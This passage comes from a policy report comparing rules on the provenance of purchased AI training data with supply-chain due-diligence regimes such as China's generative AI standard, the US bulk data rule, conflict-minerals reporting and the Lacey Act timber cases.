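CRIF lost on either theory, and the case did not involve AI. Under the court's approach, a buyer with its own legal basis could in principle use data that reached it through someone else's breach. That is nearly the opposite of the presumption of taint that Mukherjee and Chang propose for copyright. The Austrian approach is fairer to a careful buyer, but it gives the people in the dataset less protection, because the regulator has to prove a separate case against each company that holds their data.

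A regulator can also intervene with the supplier. In November 2024 Italy's data protection authority formally warned the publisher GEDI about its agreement to share data with OpenAI, because GEDI seemed unable to show a proper legal basis for processing the sensitive data involved. Stopping a doubtful transfer is much easier than removing the data from a trained model, but the regulator has to learn of the deal in time.

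### China's rule for purchased data

China imposes the kind of duty that the European experts dropped. Its 2023 Interim Measures on generative AI require developers to use data from lawful sources and to respect intellectual property. The details are in a February 2024 technical document, TC260-003, and its successor, the national standard GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025. Both apply to companies that offer generative AI services to the public in China.

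The records a developer must have depend on how it obtained the data:

- for open-source data, a licence or other authorisation;
- for data it collected itself, a record of the collection, which must leave out material that others have declared off limits;
- for data from users, a record of their authorisation;
- for commercial data, a legally valid contract, together with the supplier's commitments about the data's source, quality and safety and material to support them.

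If the supplier cannot provide those commitments and supporting material, the developer should not use the data. The developer should also review what the supplier submits. Birch and Cedar would fail this test whatever their managers believed, because Birch's manager collected nothing and Cedar's refused the source list. Alder would have the signed statement and the forty names, and the question would be whether its review was good enough, given that a few telephone calls would have exposed them.

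The standard also limits content. The developer should assess a source before collecting from it, and should not collect from it if more than 5 per cent of the material is illegal or harmful under Chinese rules, which cover a good deal of political speech. The developer checks the data again after collection. TC260-003 also calls for people to inspect a random sample of at least 4,000 items from the training data as a whole, of which 98 per cent must pass.

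Percentages like these suit content that is common and only mildly harmful in small amounts, but they would do little to keep out hazardous data. If one item in 500 explained how to grow a dangerous virus, inspectors who recognised and failed every such item would expect to find about eight in a sample of 4,000. The limit is eighty, so the data would pass easily.

A GB/T standard is formally a recommendation, but it has force because many services offered to the public must pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before launch, and developers use the standard to prepare. A developer that falls short risks a refusal or a delay, which probably worries it more than a later fine. Under the Interim Measures, regulators can also order a provider to correct a breach or suspend its service. Regulators publish little about how closely they examine supplier files, so it is hard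 to know whether the paperwork leads to real checks or just to letters of commitment that every vendor signs.

### The American rule on bulk personal data

The most detailed American checks come from the Department of Justice's *Access To U.S. Sensitive Personal Data And Government-Related Data*, known as the bulk data rule. It restricts transactions that would give China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba or Venezuela, or companies and people tied to them, access to sensitive data about Americans. The rule applies above a threshold that depends on the type of data, such as 100 people for genomic data and 10,000 for health data. The Department issued the rule in *Provisions Pertaining to Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data* (2024), which cites journalists who obtained 3.6 billion location points from a data broker and used them to follow tens of thousands of military and security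 officials.

An American company may not sell or license such data to these buyers. It may hire them to work on most kinds of this data, subject to conditions. If a lab wanted a labelling firm in China to annotate the records of 20,000 American patients, the lab would have to meet government security requirements, verify the firm's identity and ownership, and log what data it sent, how, and for what use. Each year, an officer would have to certify the compliance programme and an independent auditor would have to examine it. The lab would have to keep its compliance records for ten years.

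The rule also covers data resold through intermediaries. An American company that sells bulk data to, say, a French firm must make the firm promise not to resell it to any of the listed countries, and must report any known or suspected breach of that promise within 14 days. The Department has published model wording for the clause, according to Mondaq's *Department of Justice Releases Compliance, Enforcement Guidance on Data Security Program*. A related 2024 statute, which the Federal Trade Commission enforces, does not expressly cover resale by third parties, according to the Department's answers to common questions, *Data Security Program* (2025).

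Companies must also report forbidden offers that they turn down, again within 14 days. No similar rule exists for suspicious offers of training data. In the earlier example, a fourth lab refused to buy after finding that the reseller's lawyers did not exist. It had no duty to tell anyone, so the reseller could move on to the next customer.

These checks concern where data is going and have little to do with where it came from. The Department confirms in its answers that the rule does not apply when an American company receives data from a Chinese one, so a lab could buy Americans' medical records from a broker in Shanghai without having to make any checks under this rule. In one of the rule's examples, an American business buys bulk genomic data from a European firm and needs no special clause in the contract.

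But its definition of "knowingly" would be useful in a rule on origin. A person acts knowingly if they knew a fact or "reasonably should have known" it, which comes close to negligence. The rule's examples show how the expected knowledge varies with a company's role. A fibre-optic cable operator is not responsible merely for carrying forbidden data, because it has no reason to know what passes through. A cloud company that specialises in health data and stores encrypted files for a prominent genomics clinic should have realised that the files contained genomic data. If it gives staff in a listed country access to them, it has broken the rule knowingly, even if nobody there read the files. By the same reasoning, a lab that buys legal questions every month should know what they normally cost to write.

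The prohibitions took effect in April 2025 and the audit duties that October. The government's online edition of the code, eCFR's *Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data*, still included the rule in July 2026. The maximum civil penalty is $368,136, before adjustment for inflation, or twice the transaction's value, whichever is greater. Criminal penalties apply only to wilful violations and reach $1 million and 20 years in prison. The Department modelled the regime on economic sanctions and uses the same emergency powers.

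### What a vendor's promise is worth

Most labs outside China rely mainly on contracts with their data vendors. In a warranty, the vendor promises that something is true, for example that it has the right to sell the data. In an indemnity, it promises to cover the lab's losses if somebody else sues. An audit right lets the lab inspect the vendor's records.

Investment funds have more experience than AI labs in buying data of uncertain origin. They buy "alternative data", such as card transactions or scraped prices, to help decide what to trade. If a dataset contains confidential company information, a fund that trades on it may be accused of insider trading. American law requires investment advisers to have written policies against the misuse of such information, so a fund has to be able to show that it checked the data.

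*Key Considerations for Alternative Data and AI Vendors to Investment Firms*, by the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, tells data vendors what to expect from investment funds. Funds send a questionnaire covering every source of the data, including surveys, paid subscriptions and scraping, and may ask for redacted copies of the contracts under which the vendor collected it. They ask follow-up questions about the vendor's rights, want prompt notice of any problem, and resist contracts that renew automatically without a review at least once a year. A lab could use much the same questionnaire, and the reseller of the legal questions would have struggled to produce its contracts with the forty lawyers if asked.

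Funds also want warranties about provenance, not just an indemnity for intellectual-property claims. Lowenstein Sandler suggests that vendors confirm they are "not aware of any material issues" with the data, but a vendor that never asked its own suppliers anything could truthfully say this. Such a warranty is nearly worthless to a lab worried about laundered provenance, because the lab bears the risk of whatever the vendor doesn't know. An unqualified warranty that every author consented would put that risk on the vendor, which can more easily find out.

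Questionnaires cannot stop a vendor from lying, as the Securities and Exchange Commission's 2021 case against App Annie shows. App Annie sold estimates of mobile apps' performance. App companies gave it their confidential figures in exchange for free analytics, on the understanding that it would use the figures only in aggregated, anonymous form. According to the Commission, from late 2014 to mid-2018 App Annie used the raw figures to correct its estimates, making the estimates more valuable to trading firms. The Commission said App Annie told those firms that its methods respected the app companies' consent and that it had controls to prevent misuse. App Annie settled for $10 million and its co-founder Bertrand Schmitt for $300,000, without admitting or denying the findings.

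The Commission brought this case against the seller for deceiving its customers, and did not accuse the trading firms. A buyer's questions therefore have some value even when the vendor lies, because a regulator or court can later punish the false answers. But the Commission had jurisdiction because the customers were trading shares. A lab deceived about training data would usually have to bring its own lawsuit against the vendor, which might be unable to pay damages.

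Suppose the reseller of the legal questions sold the corpus to nine labs at $500,000 each and promised to indemnify all of them. If a court counted each copied answer as a separate work, every lab would owe the subscription service at least $18.75 million in statutory damages, unless it qualified for the lower innocent rate. The nine claims on the reseller would total about $169 million. Even if it had kept all $4.5 million from its sales, it could pay less than three cents of each dollar it owed. Selling to more labs would not help, since each sale adds a claim as well as a payment. Many contracts also cap the vendor's liability at the fees it received, so a lab with such a contract would recover the same small share even from a rich vendor.

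A vendor with few assets also has little reason to be careful about what it promises. In 1986 the legal economist Steven Shavell described this as the judgment-proof problem, in which a party that cannot pay for the harm it causes takes too little care to prevent it. The most reckless reseller may therefore offer the most generous warranty. A large annotation company such as Mercor is a better guarantor, though its half-yearly revenue of $614 million overstates what it could pay, because much of that money goes to its workers. A lab can also ask for insurance or a parent company's guarantee, or hold back part of the price until it has checked the sources.

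Audit rights depend less on the vendor's wealth, but vendors have reasons to resist them. An annotation company serves competing labs and promises each of them confidentiality, so it can't let one customer search its systems freely. Funds that buy data are also reluctant to be audited. Lowenstein Sandler reports that they seldom let data vendors inspect their premises or systems, and prefer to promise reasonable cooperation if someone suspects a breach. An independent auditor who reports only whether the records are in order would ease this difficulty, and the bulk data rule already relies on an independent auditor.

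Contracts have a more basic limit when the data is hazardous. An indemnity covers the lab's own losses, so it helps only if somebody can make a claim against the lab. If lawfully purchased virology questions made a model dangerous, the harm would fall mainly on people who had no contract with anyone in the supply chain. Unless the law made the lab liable for that harm or banned the purchase, neither the lab nor its vendor would have a financial reason to write a warranty covering it into their contract.

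## Conflict minerals: tracing through the smelter

Electronics companies once had little financial reason to ask who mined their metals. The US Congress tried to change that in 2010 because armed groups in the east of the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) were making money from mines. Section 1502 of the Dodd-Frank Act, a financial regulation law, directed the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to make companies report their use of four minerals: tantalum, used in the capacitors of phones and computers; tin, used in solder; tungsten, used in cutting tools; and gold. The trade calls the first three the 3T minerals.

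Congress hoped that publicity would push buyers away from minerals that paid for fighting, but it did not ban buying them. Kavanagh points out in *Some US companies not filing conflict-mineral reports, GAO says* that a company that discovers its purchases supported conflict in the Congo faces no sanction and only has to report it.

### From the phone back to the smelter

The SEC adopted its rule in 2012. GAO's *Conflict Minerals* (2024), the last in a series by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, describes the sequence. A listed company that sells phones would go through it like this:

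1. The company decides whether any of the four minerals is necessary to making the phone or to how it works. Tantalum is, because the phone needs capacitors.
2. It makes a "reasonable country-of-origin inquiry", usually by sending its suppliers a standard questionnaire.
3. If it then has reason to believe that the minerals may have come from the DRC or an adjoining country, and may not be scrap, it investigates their source and chain of custody, following a recognised framework for due diligence.
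4. It files a public document called Form SD. If it reached the third step, it adds a conflict minerals report on what it did and found.

The trigger for the third step resembles the "reason to know" standard, but the second step requires the company to ask first. A policy of refusing all source lists, like the one Cedar might have adopted, would breach this rule even if nobody at the company suspected anything.

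The framework that companies use comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries. Its guidance has five steps:

1. Set up management systems, including a policy on suppliers and records that trace the minerals.
2. Identify and assess the risks in the supply chain.
3. Respond to those risks, by pressing a supplier to improve, suspending purchases or ending the relationship.
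4. Have an independent auditor examine due diligence at identified points in the chain.
5. Report publicly every year.

For the fourth step, the identified points are the smelters and refiners. Ore from a great many mines passes through a limited number of these plants, and the metal then spreads out again among component makers. A phone company may have about 1,000 suppliers in many tiers. It cannot visit every mine behind them, but it can ask which smelters they use. After a smelter has blended and melted several lots of ore, nobody can tell them apart in the metal, so this is also the last stage at which an auditor can compare the ore with its paperwork. (Annotation vendors come closest to this position in the data trade, and scraped data can bypass them.)

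The Responsible Minerals Assurance Process, an industry programme, audits smelters and lists those that conform to its standards. GAO estimates that 79 per cent of the companies filing in 2023 used data from such a programme. But smelters regard their source countries as commercially sensitive, so a customer may receive only a risk category or one combined list of countries for all the audited plants. The SEC rule doesn't apply to many of the companies that buy directly from smelters, and some smelters have left the programmes.

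### One bag of coltan

Coltan is the ore of tantalum. The mines around Rubaya, in the Congolese province of North Kivu, supply about 15 per cent of the world's tantalum. M23, a rebel group that Rwanda's army supports, had captured the mines by April 2024. *Who buys Rwanda's smuggled coltan* (2026), a year-long investigation by the campaign group Global Witness, describes the trade in enough detail to follow a single bag of ore.

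Suppose a trader buys 50 kilograms at Rubaya. At the rates Global Witness found, he pays $200 in "taxes" to M23 and $150 to the Rwandan government. He shows his receipt at M23's roadblocks and again at the border in Goma, where the bag crosses in view of Rwandan officials.

A bag from an approved mine would by now have a numbered tag from ITSCI, an industry scheme that has operated since 2010. Inspectors must have approved the mine as free of conflict, and in Rwanda officials of the state mining board are supposed to attach the tags. The trader's bag doesn't qualify for one, but he can get a tag in several ways, and the records then show the ore as Rwandan. One trader told Global Witness that he received tags at Kibumba, a Congolese border town. A smuggler said he could phone the Rwandan mining authorities, who would bring as many as he needed. Another described exporters in Kigali, the Rwandan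 capital, tagging coltan from Masisi, the district around Rubaya.

The exporter may mix the coltan with local production and have a laboratory measure its grade. Global Witness saw one sample with more than 41 per cent tantalum, far richer than Rwandan ore usually is. That should have made the laboratory suspicious, but it declined to comment. Middlemen then sell the ore to smelters in China and Kazakhstan. The smelter's auditor finds tags and export papers that agree with one another. A component maker turns the tantalum into capacitors, and the phone company checks its list of audited smelters and finds nothing wrong.

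The false tag therefore enters the supply chain at least two sales before the smelter, where the regime concentrates its checks. An auditor there can confirm that the paperwork is complete and still miss the fraud, unless they test the ore or ask whether the named mine could have produced it. Germany developed a chemical test that checks the ore's origin by comparing it with samples from known mines. An expert whom Global Witness interviewed said Rwanda questioned the test's reliability and refused to use it.

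### The dispute over the tags

Global Witness had already accused ITSCI in *The ITSCI Laundromat* (2022), which drew on fieldwork in more than ten mining areas of the eastern DRC and interviews with over 90 people. According to a summary of the report, officials at Lubuhu tagged about fifteen times as much tin ore in three months in early 2021 as the two approved mines nearby had produced. One trader admitted naming as the source a mine that everyone knew had been idle for a year. An official at another site said he could tag minerals without knowing their origin. Global Witness suspected similar failures at seven more tagging centres.

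ITSCI (2022) replied that the report usefully reflected some of the difficulties of working in conflict areas, but called it exaggerated, selective and inaccurate, and rejected every allegation that the scheme had facilitated misuse. Global Witness' *ITSCI is unwilling to address its failures* (2022) answered that ITSCI had failed to contest the report's substance. Although the output of small mines is hard to estimate, only an enormous error could explain a fifteenfold gap.

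The UN Security Council's investigators, the Group of Experts on the DRC, estimated that smugglers took more than 120 tonnes of coltan a month from Rubaya to Rwanda between May and October 2024. In a report that allAfrica covered in January 2025, they called this the region's worst contamination of supply chains in a decade. By July 2025 they described smuggling at "unprecedented levels". Mining Weekly's *Mineral smuggling from Congo to Rwanda at unprecedented levels, UN says* (2025) reports their finding that Rwandan authorities had inflated domestic production figures to disguise the smuggled ore. A Rwandan government spokeswoman replied that the country has a regulated and formal mining sector.

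*Major Rwandan coltan exporter bought smuggled Congolese minerals, UN report says* reports that the experts also named a buyer, Boss Mining, whose representative denied ever purchasing coltan from Rubaya. *Midterm report of the Group of Experts* (Varga, Zounmenou and colleagues, December 2025) found that M23 had come to control nearly half of coltan and tin ore production in the neighbouring province of South Kivu. A regional body set up a commission of inquiry into the smuggling, despite Rwanda's objections.

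After the experts' latest full report, in June 2026, ITSCI published trade figures in its own defence. In 2025 it recorded 6,646 tonnes of 3T exports from Rwanda, 11 per cent less than in 2024, while official exports rose by a third to 13,295 tonnes. Half of the exports were therefore outside its system, and ITSCI argued that its supply chains could not account for the increase. It had also suspended six exporters.

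The figures are less reassuring for tantalum. ITSCI's recorded exports fell by 316 tonnes, or 13 per cent, while official exports rose by 212 tonnes, or 9 per cent. Those changes imply that ITSCI recorded almost all of Rwanda's official tantalum exports in 2024 and still about four-fifths of them in 2025. A flat or falling total also doesn't establish where the ore came from, because smuggled ore may have replaced Rwandan ore. Global Witness's case is weakened by its heavy reliance on unnamed smugglers, but its customs data and the UN's findings support it.

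An exporter that loses its ITSCI tags can look for another scheme. Global Witness reports that a rival scheme, Better Mining, works with at least two companies that ITSCI had suspended, and that traders said both had bought conflict coltan while using Better Mining. Better Mining denies tagging any such ore and says Global Witness has not proved otherwise. Better Mining does not publish its members' names or the risks it finds, so outsiders have little way to check.

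### National Association of Manufacturers v. SEC

The original rule was also meant to pressure companies through their customers. A company that could not clear a product after due diligence had to describe it, in its report and on its website, as "not found to be 'DRC conflict free'". The National Association of Manufacturers, a trade body, sued.

The federal appeals court in Washington struck down this requirement in 2014 and reaffirmed its decision in August 2015, holding that it violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. American courts often let the government require businesses to disclose undisputed facts. Judge Raymond Randolph's majority thought "conflict free" was different because it made a company tell consumers that its products were "ethically tainted" even if they financed armed groups only indirectly. The majority also saw no good evidence that the label would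 reduce the fighting. Judge Sri Srinivasan dissented because he considered the phrase factual, since the rule defined it and companies could add an explanation.

The court left the rest of the rule in place and suggested that the government could compile its own list of products from the information companies gave it. A law that made labs call a model "not found to be free of stolen data" would be open to the same challenge. Requiring labs to file supplier records with a regulator would probably be safer.

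In practice, the ruling also weakened the audit and due diligence requirements. SEC staff announced in 2014 that a company needed an independent audit of its report only if it chose to call its products conflict free. Of the 1,017 companies that filed in 2023, seven submitted an audit. In April 2017, the staff said they would not recommend enforcement against companies that omitted the due diligence and the report altogether, as National Law Review explains. That statement does not bind the SEC. Ropes & Gray's *Is U.S. Conflict Minerals Disclosure Nearing an End* found that most companies have kept filing the fuller report.

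The rule was still in force in 2026. In *Conflict Minerals Disclosures Due June 1, 2026* (2026), Skadden told companies to file by June 1 and to make good-faith efforts to find the country of origin, though the relief from enforcement continued. A House committee voted 30 to 24 in January to advance a repeal bill, H.R. 7085, according to APA Engineering's *U.S. Introduces Bill to Repeal Conflict Minerals Disclosure Rules*. In June the committee's chairman and vice-chairman asked President Trump to use a power in the statute to have the requirements revised or waived on national security grounds. They argued in their letter (House Financial Services Committee, 2026) that the rule has driven American firms out of central Africa and left the minerals to China.

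### The European regulation

EU Regulation 2017/821 applies at a different point in the supply chain, to companies that import the four minerals or their metals into the EU. Its main duties began in January 2021.

| | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the duty | Listed companies whose products need the minerals | Importers of ores and metals above a yearly volume |
| Area covered | The DRC and adjoining countries | Conflict-affected and high-risk areas anywhere |
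| Main duty | Inquire, investigate if there is reason to, and report | Carry out due diligence on the OECD model |
| Audit | Only for companies that claim to be conflict free | Independent audit, unless an importer of metals shows that all its smelters comply |
| Enforcement | SEC, with staff relief since 2017 | National authorities inspect importers and order corrections |

The European duty applies closer to the smelter and requires importers to manage the risks they find, whereas the American one mostly requires a report. But the European regulation puts no duty on companies that import finished goods, and the coltan in the trader's bag would probably reach Europe inside a capacitor or a phone. The European Commission must review the regulation every three years. The first review was due by January 2023 and the second by January 2026.

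### Effects on companies, miners and violence

GAO read a random sample of 100 of the 2023 filings, so its estimates have a margin of error of up to ten percentage points. An estimated 63 per cent of companies reached a preliminary view of where their minerals came from, up from 49 per cent in 2015. About 94 per cent went on to due diligence, and 62 per cent of those, roughly 590 companies, still could not determine the origin. The share was 53 per cent in GAO's *Conflict Minerals* report on the previous year's filings. Only 15 per cent of the companies that did due diligence in 2023 could say whether their minerals had financed armed groups, and all of these reported that the minerals had not.

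Companies that don't know where their minerals came from can comply with the rule by explaining how they tried to find out. People in the industry nevertheless told GAO that the rule had made firms learn more about their supply chains and press their suppliers, partly because customers asked. Some firms dropped smelters that failed an audit.

The rule's larger aim was peace, but GAO found no evidence that it helped. GAO modelled monthly violence in 90 territories and cities in the eastern DRC from July 2004 to December 2022. The model compared places the rule was likely to affect most with places it was likely to affect less, before and after Congress passed the law. It controlled for fixed differences between places, region-wide events in a given month, mineral prices, rainfall and nearby violence. Neither the likelihood nor the number of violent events fell. Violence spread towards territories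 with small-scale gold mines, but GAO found no such spread around the 3T mines. In a separate comparison for eight neighbouring countries, up to 2015, GAO found no likely effect.

The SEC objected that GAO had inferred causes from correlations, relied on imperfect conflict data and left out studies that reached other conclusions. GAO changed parts of the model and got much the same results. It said the omitted studies were irrelevant or did not meet its standards. The model also cannot cleanly separate the effects of the American law from those of a Congolese ban on small-scale mining, because GAO used the ban in deciding which places to count as most affected. The Congolese government imposed the ban in three eastern provinces from September 2010 to March 2011, just after Congress acted.

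Other studies are more pessimistic. GAO cites a 2023 study estimating that the law roughly doubled the probability of conflict in the DRC through 2016. That study also found evidence of job losses at 3T mines, and its author suggests that miners without work had more reason to join armed groups. Another study of the years before 2013 found more looting and violence against civilians, perhaps because armed groups were replacing lost income. The economists Dominic Parker, Jeremy Foltz and David Elsea estimated in 2016 that the law and the boycott that followed raised the probability of infant death in villages near the affected mines by at least 143 per cent. They suggest that mothers could afford less health care.

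Most of the favourable evidence comes from the mines themselves. A 2017 State Department cable credited tracing schemes with reducing armed groups' presence around 3T mines. A 2020 report on mining communities found that households in areas with such schemes reported less interference by undisciplined soldiers. Both could be true even if violence across the region stayed the same or rose, since a group that leaves a tin mine can go somewhere else. Some of the improvement may have come from industrial companies that took over mines and brought their own guards. All of this research predates M23's capture of Rubaya.

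Experts told GAO they would not expect a disclosure rule alone to reduce the violence much. Minerals help pay for a conflict that also has ethnic, political and foreign causes, and armed groups can raise money by taxing households, crops and roads.

Gold was the easiest mineral to switch to. It is valuable for its weight, easy to melt and hard to trace, and much of the DRC's gold goes to jewellers in the Middle East and Asia whom the SEC rule does not cover. Smuggling also saves money. By one 2021 estimate, exporting small-scale gold legally cost 12 or 19 per cent of its value, depending on the province. A survey published in 2023 found armed groups, army units or criminal networks interfering at 55 per cent of small-scale gold sites, compared with 35 per cent of 3T sites.

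## Timber: due care and proof of legal harvest

Under the Lacey Act, a company that imports illegally felled wood into the United States can lose the wood and, depending on what it knew, face prosecution. An American phone company that traces its tantalum to a rebel-held mine, by contrast, only has to report it. Congress passed the Lacey Act in 1900 to stop poachers from killing birds in one state and selling them in another, and extended it in 2008 to wood felled in breach of foreign law.

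### From a foreign stump to an American offence

The Congressional Research Service's *Criminal Lacey Act Offenses* (2025) describes the offence as having two steps. First, someone takes, possesses, transports or sells a plant in breach of an underlying law. Then someone imports, buys or sells that plant. The importer need not have broken the foreign law, no foreign court need have ruled on the breach, and the breach need not be a crime in the country concerned. But American prosecutors must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the breach happened.

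For plants, U.S. Congress' *Lacey Act Amendments of 1981* (1981) now covers only those foreign laws that deal with theft, logging in protected areas or without authorisation, unpaid royalties and taxes, and export limits. The consequences depend on what the importer knew.

| Importer's state of mind | Consequence |
|---|---|
| Knew the wood was illegal | Felony: up to five years in prison and a $250,000 fine |
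| Did not know, but would have known with due care | Misdemeanour: up to one year in prison and a $100,000 fine, or a civil penalty |
| Could not have known even with due care | No penalty, but the government can take the wood |

A felony requires the importer to know that the wood was illegal in some way, but not which law the loggers broke. The Act does not define due care. A 1981 Senate report described it as the care a reasonably prudent person would take in the same circumstances, with a higher standard for people with more knowledge and responsibility. A national flooring chain therefore has to check more than a carpenter does. Certificates can help show due care, but the Forest Legality Initiative points out that they cannot make illegally harvested wood legal.

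Forfeiture applies regardless of the importer's culpability. A separate statute protects innocent owners from civil forfeiture, but not if the property is illegal to possess. In 2005 the Ninth Circuit held that a shipment of king crab would be illegal to possess if the government proved a violation of Russian law. The Congressional Research Service finds it unclear what wildlife an innocent owner could keep under that reasoning. Under a similar rule for data, Alder, the lab that believed the reseller's forty invented names, might escape punishment but would lose the corpus. Whether it should also lose a model trained on the corpus is a harder question.

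Importers of many wood products must also file a declaration giving the scientific name, value, quantity and country of harvest. An importer that doesn't know the species or country can list every possibility. APHIS, the agency that handles the declarations, asks for no further supply-chain documents but says importers should know their supply chain.

### Gibson Guitar

Gibson bought ebony fingerboard blanks, sawn strips used to make part of a guitar's neck, through a supplier whose exporter was in Madagascar. Madagascar had banned the felling of ebony and the export of unfinished ebony in 2006. In June 2008 a Gibson employee visited Madagascar on a trip sponsored by a non-profit. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Gibson Guitar Corp. Agrees to Resolve Investigation into Lacey Act Violations*, the organisers told him that fingerboard blanks counted as unfinished. He also visited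 the exporter and learned that the wood there was under seizure.

He passed this on to his superiors. Nobody investigated, and Gibson received four more shipments between October 2008 and September 2009. Federal agents seized wood from one of its factories that November.

In August 2012 Gibson agreed to pay a $300,000 penalty and $50,000 to a conservation foundation. It also gave up its claim to Madagascar ebony from shipments invoiced at $261,844 and promised a compliance programme. In return the government deferred prosecution, so no court decided whether Gibson had known the wood was illegal or had merely failed to take due care.

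Gibson's managers kept quiet, much as Birch's did. A due care standard does not require deciding whether such silence is wilful blindness, because a prudent buyer would have investigated the employee's report.

### Lumber Liquidators

Lumber Liquidators, the largest American retailer of hardwood flooring, identified oak from the Russian Far East as a red flag in its 2010 compliance manual, but it did not distribute the manual widely or follow it. National Law Review describes one supplier that claimed to sell Mongolian oak harvested in Germany. Employees discovered that Mongolian oak isn't found in Germany, yet the company kept relying on the supplier's claims.

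The most telling evidence was a genuine Russian logging permit that smugglers had used repeatedly. In 2013, the company's own imports under it exceeded the permit's allowance of Mongolian oak by more than 800 per cent, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Lumber Liquidators Inc. Pleads Guilty to Environmental Crimes*. Staff could have discovered the overuse by comparing the company's total purchases with the permit. On other occasions, the company declared Mongolian oak as Welsh oak, and merpauh from Myanmar as Indonesian mahogany.

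The company pleaded guilty in October 2015 to one customs felony, importing goods through false statements, and four misdemeanours under the Lacey Act. There was considerable evidence that the company had ignored warnings, but for the Lacey Act counts prosecutors needed to prove only a lack of due care. They did not have to show that anyone at the company knew the trees were illegal.

In February 2016 a judge imposed $13.15 million in fines, forfeitures and other payments, a little over 1 per cent of the company's annual sales, and five years' probation. The compliance plan probably constrained the company more than the fine did. Saunders (2015), in *For Lumber Liquidators, Lacey Penalties Go Far Beyond Fines*, and the law firm Pillsbury describe its main terms:

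- The company had to consider corruption, logging and export bans, possible substitution of species, and unusual prices when it assessed a supplier.
- It had to arrange an audit at each supplier's premises, and quarterly visits to those with medium or high risk.
- It had to check the species of randomly chosen products.
- A compliance officer had to report regularly to the board, and outside auditors had to review the programme.
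- If the plan was not in place within three months, hardwood flooring imports had to stop.

These terms were stricter than Gibson's, and Pillsbury asked whether prosecutors were trying to expand the meaning of due care. Saunders welcomed the plan as a guide to what officials expected, since the Act gives importers little detail. But prosecutors had negotiated it with a company that was admitting to crimes, so other importers could not be sure whether all prudent buyers must visit every supplier, or only those with a record like Lumber Liquidators'.

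### The European checks

The EU's Timber Regulation, which applied from March 2013, also banned illegal wood, but it specified in advance the checks companies had to make. A company that first placed timber on the EU market had to collect information on the species, country of harvest, quantity, supplier and legal documents. It then had to assess the risk that the wood was illegal and, unless that risk was negligible, reduce it, for example by getting more documents or independent verification. Companies further down the chain only had to record whom they bought from and sold to.

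Authorities could act against an importer for inadequate checks without proving that anyone had felled a particular tree illegally. In 2016 a Swedish court found that a general certificate from Myanmar was not enough for the teak importer Almträ Nordic, because the certificate did not show who had harvested the wood or where.

The Deforestation Regulation, which replaces the Timber Regulation, covers cattle, cocoa, coffee, oil palm, rubber and soya as well as timber. Goods must come from land not deforested since the end of 2020, and their producers must have followed local law. Importers must collect the coordinates of every plot the goods came from and, before selling them in the EU, file a due diligence statement taking responsibility for them. A timber shipment without this evidence is unlawful even if all the wood was legally harvested.

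The EU has postponed its deforestation regulation twice, from December 2024 to December 2025 and then by another year. It now applies from 30 December 2026 for large firms and 30 June 2027 for micro and small ones, according to the European Commission's *Delay until December 2026 and other developments*. But small firms that the Timber Regulation already covers do not get the later date, according to EU Reporter's *Final steps taken to ensure smooth entry into application* (2025), so most small timber importers must comply from December 2026. Mercer's *EU deforestation deadline puts coffee traceability to the test* (2026) reports that both dates are unchanged.

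The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2025/2650* (2025) postponed the rules a second time and amended them, partly because officials expected far more traffic than the filing system could handle. Only the company that first places goods on the market, or exports them, now files a full statement. The next company keeps that statement's reference number, and later ones record only their suppliers and business customers. Large companies further down the chain still have to investigate if they receive a well-founded warning before they sell. Small producers in low-risk countries who sell their own goods in the EU can file a single simplified declaration and give a postal address instead of coordinates.

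Each EU country must check at least 1 per cent of the companies dealing in goods from low-risk countries each year, 3 per cent for standard risk and 9 per cent for high risk. It must also check 9 per cent, by quantity, of the goods from high-risk countries. The Commission rates Brazil as standard risk, so most importers of Brazilian wood can expect no inspection in a given year. The maximum fine for a company must be at least 4 per cent of its EU turnover.

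### Genuine permits for trees that did not exist

Much illegal tropical timber has genuine documents. In the Brazilian Amazon, a forester surveys the trees on a property before logging begins. The state then issues a permit for a volume of each species, which becomes a credit in an electronic system. Every truckload uses up some of the credit.

Suppose a property has 20 trees of ipê, a dense hardwood popular for decking, and they would yield 100 cubic metres. The forester lists 60 trees and 300 cubic metres by inventing some trees and recording cheaper species as ipê. The owner now has credits for 200 cubic metres of ipê that does not exist. He can sell them to someone who has cut ipê on Indigenous land, and the stolen logs then have a valid permit and matching transport documents. The importer's file looks perfect because the false statement is in the survey, which comes before all the other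 documents.

In a 2018 study, Pedro Brancalion and colleagues compared logging permits in the eastern Amazon with the volumes expected from Brazil's national forest inventory. The permits listed much more timber from the most valuable species than the inventory predicted. Loggers naturally choose forests rich in ipê, a valuable hardwood, so this difference alone did not prove fraud. The researchers therefore visited logging sites and confirmed fraud for the most valuable species.

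In 2023 Caroline Franca and colleagues followed the wood further along the supply chain, combining permits, transport records and production figures for ipê from the state of Pará. They looked for missing permits, implausibly high volumes and discrepancies between one stage and the next. More than three quarters of the ipê that entered supply chains between 2009 and 2019 had at least one of these warning signs. An importer could not have relied on the papers for that wood, though it was not necessarily illegal.

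Peru also had a problem with invented trees in logging plans. Its forest inspectors visited concessions to look for the trees or stumps at the coordinates in the plan. Matt Finer and colleagues reported in 2014 that the authorities suspected major violations at 68 per cent of the concessions they had inspected. However, the wood sold under an invented tree's permit may already be abroad by the time an inspector finds no stump.

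The coordinates that the EU requires do not solve this problem. Satellite images can show whether somebody has cleared a plot for cattle, but they are much less useful when the plot is a standing forest with a genuine permit and the logs came from somewhere else. Comparing quantities works better, as the Russian permit showed.

The same arithmetic would have helped Alder. Forty lawyers writing 50,000 answers at two hours each would need 2,500 hours apiece, well over a year of full-time work. If the reseller said the project had taken three months, Alder could have concluded that the named lawyers had not written all the answers themselves.

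### Testing the wood

The amended EU regulation lets inspectors use anatomical, chemical or DNA analysis when documents raise doubts. Each method answers a different question.

Wood anatomists examine a sample's cells under magnification. They can usually identify the genus, and sometimes the species, but not the forest it came from. Alex Wiedenhoeft and colleagues used this method in 2019 on 73 wood products from major American retailers and found false or misleading claims about 45 of them (62 per cent). They also tested American experts on samples of known identity. Accuracy ranged from 6 to 92 per cent, so a result depends heavily on who examines the wood. Together, the experts could examine only about 830 samples a year.

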